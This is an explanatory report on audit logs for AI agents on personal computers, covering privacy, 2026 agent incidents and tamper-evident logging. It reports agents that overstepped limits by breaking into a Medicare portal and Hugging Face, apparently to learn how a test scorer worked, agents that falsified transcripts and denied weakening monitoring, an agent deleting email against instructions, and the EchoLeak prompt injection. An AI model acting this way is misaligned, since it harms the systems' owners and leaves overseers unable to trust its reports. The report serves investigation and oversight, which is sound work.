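# Audit logs for AI agents on personal computers and the privacy of the machine's owner

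## What an agent's log records and whom it exposes

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's screen, mouse, keyboard, files or browser. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens programs, clicks buttons and fills in forms. It may take dozens of steps that nobody watches, so anyone who later wants to know what it did needs a record. An audit log is a record from which someone other than the actor can establish who did what, and when. On a personal computer, a full log of the agent's actions also captures a good deal of private information, because the agent works on the same screen that people use to bank, read their mail and talk to their families.

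Before most of today's agent products existed, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued that activity logs would help investigators tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made auditability one of its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during its work and afterwards. It is harder to decide who counts as authorised, especially on a machine that several people share or that an employer owns.

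In a hypothetical household, a mother owns a laptop that her adult son also uses. He asks an agent to pay the €84 electricity bill from her account. In a second browser window beside the payment page, the mother's webmail is open to an email from her sister, who writes that a biopsy has found a tumour and that the mother should get tested too.

### The observe-and-act loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the agent's work as a cycle. An application sends the user's request to the model, which returns one or more actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a point or typing some text. The application carries out the actions and sends back the results, with any new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete and replies in text. OpenAI documents much the same cycle, and so does Google's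 *Computer use*, except that Google's first request already includes a screenshot. To pay a bill, for example, the agent takes a screenshot, clicks the amount field, types 84.00, clicks the Pay button and takes another screenshot to check for a confirmation.

The model acts on the laptop only through the application, which handles every request and result and is therefore the obvious place to write a log. A log of the model's requests alone could list actions that never took place, such as a click on Pay. In OpenAI's interface, the status "completed" on a request means only that the model has finished writing it, and the application must still execute it. Claude can request several actions in one batch, and if one fails, the application must skip the rest and report them as not executed.

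Batching also reduces the number of screenshots. Claude typically requests one at the end of a batch, so there may be no image of the screen between the typed amount and the click. Even more actions can go without a screenshot when the model writes code. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model use scripts to operate the interface, and a single script can contain many actions, loops and conditions. The log entry is then the script and its output, unless the program that runs the script records each click separately.

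### The kinds of record

The shortest kind of log entry is the event record, which describes one action in text. For the bill, the records might read: left click at 610, 388; type 84.00; left click at 610, 455. The aunt does not appear in them. The mother appears if the agent typed her customer number or password, and the times show when the son had the agent working. An investigator cannot tell from these records that the second click landed on Pay. The coordinates refer to the screenshot that the model received, which the application may have shrunk first, so the investigator needs both the screenshot and the scale factor to find the button.

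Peng and Li (2026) propose a fuller log entry in *What Did It Actually Do?*. They interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, a personal computer-use agent, and found that participants wanted to know afterwards what the agent had touched and changed, not just to get more warnings beforehand. Their prototype, AgentTrace, links each action to the resource it touched, the authority behind it, its trigger and any change that outlasts the task. In the household, the action is a payment, the resource is the mother's account, the authority is her saved login, the trigger is the son's request, and the lasting changes are the €84 spent and perhaps a card number saved on the electricity company's site. The log can record all of this without quoting the aunt's email.

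Peng and Li then tested the prototype on 12 other people, who examined three agent sessions. Participants correctly answered 61.3% of factual questions about the agent's actions with a chat-style summary and a simplified log, and 84.7% with AgentTrace. With AgentTrace they also found 3.8 of 5 risky actions on average, up from 2.1. The sample was small and the interface was a mock-up. The study tested how well people read a good record, but not whether a real agent's log would contain all those fields or whether the entries would be true.

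An investigator can use a screenshot to read the amount on the payment page, see which button lay under the pointer and look for text that might have misled the agent, none of which coordinates can show. The same picture of the desktop contains the aunt's name and diagnosis, the mother's address and any message that arrived for the son. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this incidental visual privacy exposure, where the agent captures sensitive content that the task does not need because it shares the screen with content the task does need. They planted private details in 28 phone tasks and scored how much of that material an observer could infer from the screenshots of successful runs. Raw screenshots scored 0.766. Anonymising the text only lowered the score to 0.752, since phone screens also show faces, photos and health widgets. Masking whatever the task did not require lowered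 it to 0.268, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. In a broader test of 116 tasks, it completed 64 with the mask and 77 without it. A laptop with several windows open probably exposes more than a phone does. In the user study for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy tool for web agents, participants stressed screenshots more than any other privacy-related element.

Many agents also read the screen as text from the accessibility tree. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, describes this tree as the browser's structured view of a page, with the role, name, state and value of each element. A log built on it can record the Pay button by name. It also covers different content than a screenshot, in ways an owner may not expect. Screenshots in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* capture only the page, not the surrounding desktop, so the aunt's email stays out of the image. But the page text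 can include elements outside the visible area, such as the mother's earlier bills further down. The application also reports the titles and addresses of all open tabs. Webmail sites commonly put an email's subject line in the tab title, so the words "biopsy result" could enter the record even though the agent never opened the email.

A transcript is the full text of a session, including the user's requests, the agent's replies and its calls to tools. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the word "log" more broadly, for any record that arises from using an AI system. The transcript preserves the son's instruction, so if he asked for one payment and the agent also signed his mother up for automatic payments, it shows that he didn't ask for the automatic payments. It also exposes him more than the other records do, because people explain themselves to an assistant.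 "Mum's in hospital, so use her login" reveals her health, her absence and his use of her password in one line. A complete transcript also holds the page text and screenshots, because the results of each action go back to the model as part of the conversation.

Models also produce reasoning text, in which they work through the task before acting. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), intent and safety-relevant behaviour often appear there before they show in the agent's actions. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log this text, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This is the most intrusive text for the household because it can contain conclusions that nobody wrote down, such as that the mother may carry a hereditary risk or might prefer to pay in instalments.

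Reasoning text has limits as evidence. The Claude models that support Anthropic's current tool omit it by default and supply a summary if the developer asks for one, while Google's Gemini 3 models return a stated intent with each action. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) rate reasoning text among the most useful evidence for finding causes, but caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. An investigator can treat it as a lead and check it against the events.

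### Why the email may be evidence

Two kinds of failure make it harder to leave the aunt's email out of the log. One is a leak of information from one part of a person's life into another. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on tasks across email, calendars and to-do lists, and 12 of them disclosed information that did not belong in the context in more than half of the scenarios. Suppose the agent asks the electricity company for more time to pay and mentions a tumour in the family. The event record contains the sentence it typed, but only the screenshot or the screen text could establish where the agent found out about the tumour.

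The other failure is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a page or message. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues write that to diagnose such a case properly, investigators need the email the system took in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. If the agent in the household had paid the wrong company, an investigator would have good reason to read every message on the screen, including the aunt's.

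### Who has a stake in the record

The owner is the person or organisation the machine belongs to, and the user is the person who works at it. The two are often different, as when an employee uses a laptop that belongs to their employer, or when several relatives share a computer that one of them owns. The developer is the company that makes and runs the agent.

| Party | In the example | Needs from the record | Gives up to it |
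|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The mother | Proof of what left her account and what changed on her laptop | Bank details, correspondence, hints about her health |
| User | The son | Proof of what he asked for and what the agent added | His words, his mistakes, the hours he was at the machine |
| Employer | None at home; the owner of a work laptop | An account of what the agent did with company data | Confidential business on the screen |
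| Developer | The maker of the agent | Enough detail to find and repair a fault | Details of how its system works, and evidence for claims against it |
| Investigator | The bank's fraud team, for instance | The order of events, the authority behind them, the content the agent read | Little of its own, but it must guard what it reads |
| Third party | The aunt | Notice if the agent passed on her news, and a way to object | A diagnosis she sent to one person |

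The son's position shows why attribution, which means telling from the record whether the agent or a person performed an action, takes more than a login name. The electricity company's records would show a payment from the mother's account, though she did not ask for it and the son did not click the button. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent itself, any sub-agents and the service that receives the request. For them, the useful question is whose authority the agent exercised, for what task and through which chain of delegation. Screenshots may not be enough to answer this. Ezell and colleagues note that browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

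A household that keeps no log is still exposed, because the aunt's email could leave the laptop before anyone decides whether to keep one. Anthropic states that a session's screenshots and keystrokes stay in the environment of whoever runs the application, but the images still pass through its servers, under separate retention rules. OpenAI also receives the page text or screenshots, and warns that switching off storage in a request does not remove every form of retention. It notes in its integration guide that screenshots an application saves on the host machine remain there until someone removes them.

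### Audit logs, debugging logs, memory and monitoring

Much of what agents record today is meant to help programmers. Anthropic's documentation offers a sample function, under the heading "Log actions for debugging", that records each action, its parameters and its result. This is enough to find out why a click missed, but the function has no field for who gave the order or what permission covered it. A programmer who passes every result to it also copies each screenshot into the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that a tool history may likewise show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract it. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, and one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action. A single researcher did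 most of the coding, and the counts reflect only what outsiders can learn about these systems, because the sources may omit controls that exist in practice. An audit log must also resist tampering by the people and programs it concerns. Techniques such as hash chains, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the previous one, serve this purpose.

Unlike an audit log, an assistant's memory is meant for the assistant itself. The agent stores facts about the user, such as the account they usually use to pay the electricity bill, and consults them in later sessions. Memory can still serve its purpose when a stored fact is wrong or the user deletes it. Because a stored fact can also cause an action, Peng and Li include memory retrieval among the triggers that a trace should record. Microsoft Recall is a Windows feature that serves as a memory for the user, saving screenshots so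 that users can search their own past activity.

A log of an agent's actions can also be used to monitor a person. The timestamps that show when the agent was at the payment page also place the son at the laptop on a Tuesday morning, and an employer could read an employee's log in the same way. Whether the log becomes a form of monitoring depends partly on its scope, such as whether recording continues while the agent is idle, and partly on its use, including who can search it, whether they can search by person, and how long it is kept. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers or auditors who do not need them. They ask for limits on purpose, access and retention, and for a way to extract the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. European law likewise imposes duties to keep logs and to minimise personal data.

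Researchers disagree about how much to keep. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, extend it if an investigation requires, and put redacted versions into incident reports. Shi and DiFranzo argue that retaining everything does not solve the problem, and would give each audience a limited view drawn from a common record of the action. Somebody would still have to hold that record. The cases from 2024 to 2026 have to show which record is sufficient for an investigation and what turns a record into surveillance. In the household, both questions apply to the picture of the aunt's email, which is the most private item in the file and may be the only proof of why the agent acted as it did.

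## What logs had to show in the agent incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for its own research broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both intrusions happened on company systems rather than personal computers, but they are the most useful cases to start from because the organisations involved have published enough to show which record revealed each intrusion and what nobody could work out from it.

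### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

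Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the aftermath of the breach through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the prime minister's anger at OpenAI's delay, but the correspondence shows that the Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay.

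As far as those emails show, Services Australia had not noticed the breach. OpenAI found it by going back through records of its agents' runs. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found "no evidence" that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. That finding is close to proof if the records held every command and reply, but if some were missing, the agent could have opened a file without OpenAI finding out.

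Services Australia could not check this from the email, although OpenAI offered supporting evidence. Its staff first had to confirm that the flaw existed, which they did on 15 September. To find out what the intruder had actually done, they would then have to compare OpenAI's record with the agency's own server logs from one morning in June. An organisation that deletes such logs after 60 days would no longer have had them. In late September, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) still described three other government systems as potentially compromised.

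### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face detected a break-in within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several of them and flagged the intrusion. When it published the disclosure, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose agent had attacked it or which model the agent ran on.

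Part of the evidence came from the attacking agents' own logs. The agents had used a third party's cloud sandbox as their base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs from it while shutting the agents out. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, matched against the logs of Hugging Face's own platform. Brian Kuan, who develops a logging tool for agents, cites these figures in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. According to the article, someone reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break.

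Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards rejected the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company then ran an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own machines, so the credentials in the log never left the company.

None of this identified the attacker, and OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff traced an alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test and decided that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised server offline, and testing resumed two days later. A third alert, on 19 July, led them to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face the next day, it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the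 name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The match between the two companies' records identified the attacker. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

The motive took longer to work out. Hugging Face inferred from the actions that "the agent" had wanted to steal the solutions to a test it was taking. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. With only an action log, Hugging Face had mistaken many agents for one and inferred a plausible motive that was probably wrong.

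The roughly 1,300 transcripts had weaknesses too. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some broke off early. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, in small and obvious ways. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

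OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wants investigators in future cases to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models again.

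### A deleted inbox and a false denial

An accident on a personal machine left much less evidence. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, described on the social network X how OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had told the agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. Her orders to stop, sent from her phone, had no effect, so she had to run to the computer to halt it. Yue said her inbox was so large that the agent had condensed the conversation to save space and lost her original instruction.

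A transcript of the chat would contain Yue's instruction, and the mail account would show which emails were missing. Neither would show whether the instruction was still in the model's input when it deleted them. To test her explanation, an investigator would need a copy of that input, which on an email task would also contain emails.

Asking an agent what it did is no substitute for logs, because it may answer falsely. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's agents had falsely denied weakening its monitoring.

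### The questions a log must answer

In each of these cases, someone who was not there needed to know who acted, on whose instruction, with what permission, on what data and with what result. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, approach the same problem from the other end. They ask what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, and arrive at five dimensions. Three of them correspond to the questions:

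| Question | What made it hard to answer | Dimension in *Auditable Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Hugging Face had a log of the attack by 16 July but did not connect it to OpenAI until 20 July | Responsibility attribution |
| On whose instruction? | Yue's order to wait may have dropped out of the model's input | Responsibility attribution |
| With what permission? | OpenAI's agent had a research task, which did not authorise it to break into a portal | Policy checkability |
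| On what data? | OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, but Services Australia could not verify this from the email | Action recoverability |
| With what result? | Yue had to work out which emails were gone | Action recoverability |

Action recoverability requires a log detailed enough for an auditor to reconstruct each action. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer, the auditor cannot do this. Policy checkability means that an auditor can determine from the log whether the agent followed a given rule. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a certain field and none of the relevant entries has that field, the log is insufficient no matter how many entries it contains. Suppose the mother in the household example had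 a rule that the agent must get her approval for any payment above €50. A log without a field for approvals could include every click and screenshot of the €84 payment and still not show whether the agent broke her rule.

The two remaining dimensions concern the record as a whole. Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the failed attempts, retries and approvals around an action. In the Medicare case, a log that began with the successful break-in would have left out the failure at the statistics institute, and with it the best sign of how the agent came to be there. Gaps are also ambiguous, since a missing approval can mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open. Evidence integrity means that nobody could have changed the record unnoticed.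 Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any protection against such changes.

Their evidence that most systems fall short is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. A project with such flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan did not examine the records, and it covered no commercial products.

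Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. A model typically needs between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. The harmless calls in the tests were operations such as database queries and file reads, so the result is little guide to the overhead of saving a screenshot at every step. Aegis was also more reliable at recording which program made a call than at recording the chain of people and agents behind it. In the household, its log might show that the agent made the payment but not that the son had asked for it.

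For cases where logs are missing, researchers tested marking each agent's text with a hidden statistical signal. With all names removed, an auditor who held the key could still attribute about 21% to 24% of a joint text to the right agent, compared with at most about 4% using other methods. This could help establish which agent wrote a message, but it cannot recover an unlogged click. The same research group built all three tools behind these results and has not yet fully audited any system. It also has not resolved how to reconcile detailed records with data minimisation, the legal principle that nobody should process more personal data than the purpose requires.

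The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Traceable identity, which concerns who acted, is a separate principle, and so is least privilege, which means giving an agent no more access than its task needs. This separation is useful because a log can record an identity or a permission only if another part of the system has already defined it. Bengio and colleagues also hold that no single party can make agents secure and trustworthy, since developers, cloud providers, open-source projects and the organisations that deploy agents each control a part.

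### What ordinary owners can tell from a record

A company can hire specialists to read its logs, but the owner of a laptop usually has to read them alone. The AgentTrace study by Peng and Li gives some idea of how well owners would manage. Its participants had all used tools based on language models, but their technical experience varied. They reviewed three sessions. In one, the agent got a Python project to run. In another, it installed a third-party skill, an add-on that extends what an agent can do. In the third, it automated a task and left a program running in the background. Each participant saw every session both as a summary with a simplified log and in AgentTrace, in varying order.

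With the summary, participants often understood that the task had succeeded but not what else had changed. AgentTrace made the largest difference to their cleanup plans, raising the average score from 1.6 to 3.4 out of 4. Someone with only the summary might propose uninstalling the agent, while participants with AgentTrace more often named the settings file to restore or the scheduled task to remove. Their sense of control rose from 3.4 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

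Some of the improvement may come from the design of the study. Participants saw the same sessions in both conditions, so they may have remembered details from the first viewing. Varying the order spreads that advantage across the two interfaces but doesn't remove it. AgentTrace also gave participants information about permissions and causes that a simplified log would probably lack, so the better layout cannot explain all of the improvement.

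The 16 earlier interviews suggest why a plain list of events is not enough. Twelve participants knew that agents were risky but could not explain what a skill could do. Some had thought of passwords and documents but not of background programs or changed system settings, and several doubted that uninstalling an agent would remove everything it left behind. One cared more about a list of what was still on the machine than about the history. An owner can get that list without screenshots if the log records each lasting change as it happens.

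### Blocking bad actions or recording them

A log does not restore deleted email, and many people would rather have an agent that cannot delete it. The Hugging Face case supports that preference. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous cyber activity during the test, and Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Blocking can also protect privacy better than logging. A filter could check the screen showing the aunt's diagnosis, allow or block the payment, and discard the image at once, whereas a log is meant to retain what it records.

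Nian and colleagues reply that blocking itself creates a need for records, because someone has to be able to find out why the filter stopped one action and allowed another, and who overruled it. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that its developers selected, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that takes a hundred steps to do the household's paperwork would cause about one false alarm, and the owner would need a way to see what had happened.

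A filter can also enforce only the rules it has, and the click that pays the electricity bill looks the same whether or not the mother agreed to it. When an agent fails at one site and moves on to another, as in the Medicare case, the failure can serve as a warning only if it is recorded and somebody reads the record in time. Even that may not be enough, because staff read OpenAI's alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

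There is little technical conflict between blocking and logging, since a program that checks each action before it runs can log its decision in the same few milliseconds. A system that blocks actions therefore has no reason to go without a log, but it can store less in it. An entry stating that the filter allowed a payment of €84 under a certain rule does not need a picture of the aunt's email.

### From company systems to a laptop

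The method that identified OpenAI's agents would also work at home. An owner can compare the agent's log with records that other parties hold, such as a bank statement or the electricity company's payment history. If the bank statement shows a payment that the log lacks, the log is incomplete or someone else paid. The comparison only works while both records exist, and questions can arise late, as the 83 days in the Medicare case show.

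Hugging Face analysed its log on its own machines, and the same approach also suits the household's laptop. The laptop's log may contain passwords and medical news, and an owner who pastes it into an online assistant to ask what went wrong shares all of that with another company. A model that runs on the laptop would avoid this, if the machine is powerful enough. Even without one, the log should be short enough to read. At one action a minute, a session of forty actions takes forty minutes, while the Hugging Face log would take twelve days.

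Attribution is harder on a home computer. Agents did everything in OpenAI's test environment, so investigators only had to tell one agent from another. On the laptop, the son and the agent share a mouse, a browser and a login, so the log must record which of them made each click. Companies also have people whose job is to respond to alerts. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models, which is far more than anyone will spend on a missing folder of photographs.

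The search that uncovered the Medicare breach is the hardest practice to apply to personal computers. OpenAI could search billions of runs because they were its own tests and training exercises. A similar search through customers' sessions might reveal a fault that had deleted files on thousands of computers, a pattern no single owner could see. But the developer would have to keep those sessions and run software over whatever had been on the screen, including letters from relatives who didn't know about the agent.

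## How a log is made tamper-evident

An owner who compares an agent's log with a bank statement needs to know that nobody has edited the log. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta et al., 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists have come across tampered logs. On a shared laptop, either an intruder or a user could tamper with the log. In the household example, the son could delete an entry to hide a payment, and the mother could alter one to support a claim against the agent's developer.

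Software cannot stop someone with full control of a computer from deleting its files. Schneier and Kelsey write in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention an investigator who attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. Most designs provide only tamper evidence, which means that someone can still change the log but a later check will reveal the change.

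### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any text or file into a short string, called a hash, that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a thousand screenshots. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash.

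In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the previous fingerprint. If e(i) is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

A toy function makes this easy to check by hand. Each entry is represented by a number, and the starting fingerprint is zero. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of 7 times the previous fingerprint plus the entry's number. The last column shows the result if someone changes the typed amount from 84 to 48.

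| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the payment page | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2. Click the amount field | 102 | 809 | 809 |
| 3. Type 84 | 84 (edited: 48) | 747 | 711 |
| 4. Click Pay | 103 | 332 | 080 |
| 5. Take a screenshot | 104 | 428 | 664 |

For entry 3, 7 × 809 + 84 = 5,747, so its fingerprint is 747. If the son changes the amount but leaves the stored fingerprints alone, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 711 where the log has 747, and the fingerprints of entries 4 and 5 don't match either. If he corrects only the fingerprint of entry 3, the one for entry 4 still doesn't match, because 332 was computed from 747. To hide the change, he has to replace every fingerprint from the edited entry to the end of the log.

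A real log needs a cryptographic function instead of the toy one. The toy function gives an entry with the number 1,084 the same fingerprint as one with 84, so the son could change a payment of €84 to €1,084 without breaking the chain. With a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, he would have no practical way to find such a match.

### Signatures, anchors and witnesses

The son can also replace all the later fingerprints, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain ends in 664 and passes every internal check. Help Net Security describes the same weakness in Halo-record, Brian Kuan's logging tool, which writes each of an agent's actions as a line in a hash chain. Someone could delete a whole day's entries and rebuild the chain, and the file would still be consistent.

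One response is to sign the fingerprints. A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a matching public key, so the son cannot produce a valid signature for 664 without the private key. But the recorder needs that key to sign, so the key is usually on the same laptop as the log. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021), in *SealFS*, warn that even signed logs are at risk once malicious code runs in the core of the operating system.

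Anchoring gives the latest hash to an outside party, or witness, so that someone who edits the log cannot also change the evidence. A witness for Halo-record periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the household's witness holds "5 entries, 428", it can expose both the edited amount and a log cut to three entries. The witness cannot read the payment or the aunt's email from the hash, but it does learn roughly when the agent was working and how much it did.

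The witness must be independent of the person whose log it verifies. Kuan has a commercial interest in this point, since he plans to fund his work through a hosted witness service, but it applies to households too. A fingerprint stored on the mother's own tablet might reassure her, but her bank would have no reason to trust it. Even with anchoring, anything the recorder has written since the last anchor can still be changed.

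### Replacing the key after every entry

Forward integrity addresses the problem of storing the key on the laptop. A log has this property if an intruder who takes over the machine cannot change earlier entries without being detected. The basic idea is to keep changing the key and to destroy each old key. Paccagnella and colleagues trace the definition to a 1997 report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee.

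Schneier and Kelsey give a full protocol. The logging machine begins with a secret key, A(0), and shares it with a trusted second machine. When it writes entry j, it uses the current key, A(j), to compute an authentication code over the latest fingerprint in the hash chain. Only someone with A(j) can produce that code. The machine then computes the next key as

A(j+1) = H(A(j))

and erases A(j). An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds A(6) but cannot run the hash function backwards to obtain A(3), so a forged entry 3 would fail the check. The trusted machine still has A(0), from which it can derive every later key and check the whole log.

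This also protects the end of the log. The intruder can delete entries 4 and 5 but cannot write valid replacements. A properly finished log ends with a closing entry that has its own code, and the intruder cannot forge one at an earlier position, so the trusted machine will detect the loss when it next receives the log.

An intruder who gains control before the machine has erased the key for the latest entry can still forge that entry. Anyone who holds A(0) can forge the entire log, so if the developer runs the trusted machine, the owner has to trust the developer. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, permanent and secure connection would not need this scheme, because it could send each entry away as soon as it wrote it.

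### Merkle trees

A hash chain is cumbersome for checking one entry in a long log. Crosby and Wallach calculate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that proving a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of chain data. Their system, based on a Merkle tree, needed a 3 KB proof.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing D and F together gives G. Hashing C and G together gives the top hash, which changes if anyone alters any of the four records. To prove that record 1 is in the log, the log's keeper gives an investigator the record, B and G. The investigator hashes the record to get A, combines A with B to get C, combines C with G, and compares the result with the known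 top hash.

The proof needs one hash per level, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so proving one entry among a million takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. The proof contains none of the other entries' text, so it is also useful for disclosing only part of a log.

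The top hash changes whenever the log grows, so a reader also needs to know that the new log still contains the old one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) considers a log's keeper who might profit from adding an entry today and removing it tomorrow. To detect this, Crosby and Wallach describe a second kind of short proof, which shows that two versions of the log agree on the entries they should share. A reader who saved yesterday's top hash can ask for this proof today, and a keeper who has since removed an entry cannot supply it.

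Someone has to ask for the proofs, so Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor. They also require readers to compare the top hashes they have received or fetch them from a public place. Otherwise the log's keeper could maintain two trees, showing the mother one that includes the €84 payment and the bank one that omits it, and each would look sound.

### What these methods detect

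Cutting off the end of a log and showing different histories to different readers are useful tests of tamper evidence, because someone can do either without leaving a visible break in the middle.

| Method | Reveals a missing end? | Reveals different histories? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by one party | No, the remaining entries still match | No, each history is consistent |
| Hash chain signed with a fixed key | No, the remaining signatures are still valid | Yes, if readers compare signed fingerprints for the same entry |
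| Key replaced after every entry | Yes, when the trusted machine checks the log | Not if the logging machine was dishonest from the start |
| Merkle tree | Yes, if a reader kept the top hash from before the cut | Yes, if readers compare top hashes |
| Outside witness | Yes, for entries before the last anchor | Yes, if readers consult the same witness |

None of these methods detects an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. If an agent types 840 and reports 84, the chain preserves the wrong amount, and only an outside record such as the bank statement would expose it. In the Hugging Face case, a hash chain could have revealed the falsified transcripts only where the agents changed text after it had entered the chain.

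None of these techniques can detect an action that never reached the log. A chain of five entries looks the same whether the agent took five actions or six. Numbering the entries does not help, because the recorder numbers only what it receives. How complete the log is therefore depends mainly on where the recorder is placed.

### Where the recorder sits

Halo-record runs inside the agent's own program, and a developer can add it with one line of code. It can record each tool call by name, along with approvals and the data the agent used. But it depends on the agent's program to supply that information, so faulty or malicious code in the same program could withhold or falsify it.

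A gateway is a separate program through which the agent's requests must pass. It can record a request even if the agent tries to hide it, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the file, browser or service. An agent with command-line access may have another way, because it can start a program whose later actions bypass the gateway.

Logging by the operating system is harder for an agent to avoid. Linux's audit system can record every file a program opens and every program that starts, regardless of what the agent reports. But Zhang notes that such a log cannot readily connect a sequence of file operations with an agent's action and the permission behind it. For example, the log could show that the browser sent data without showing that the agent had clicked Pay. Zhang finds the same limits in Windows' event tracing.

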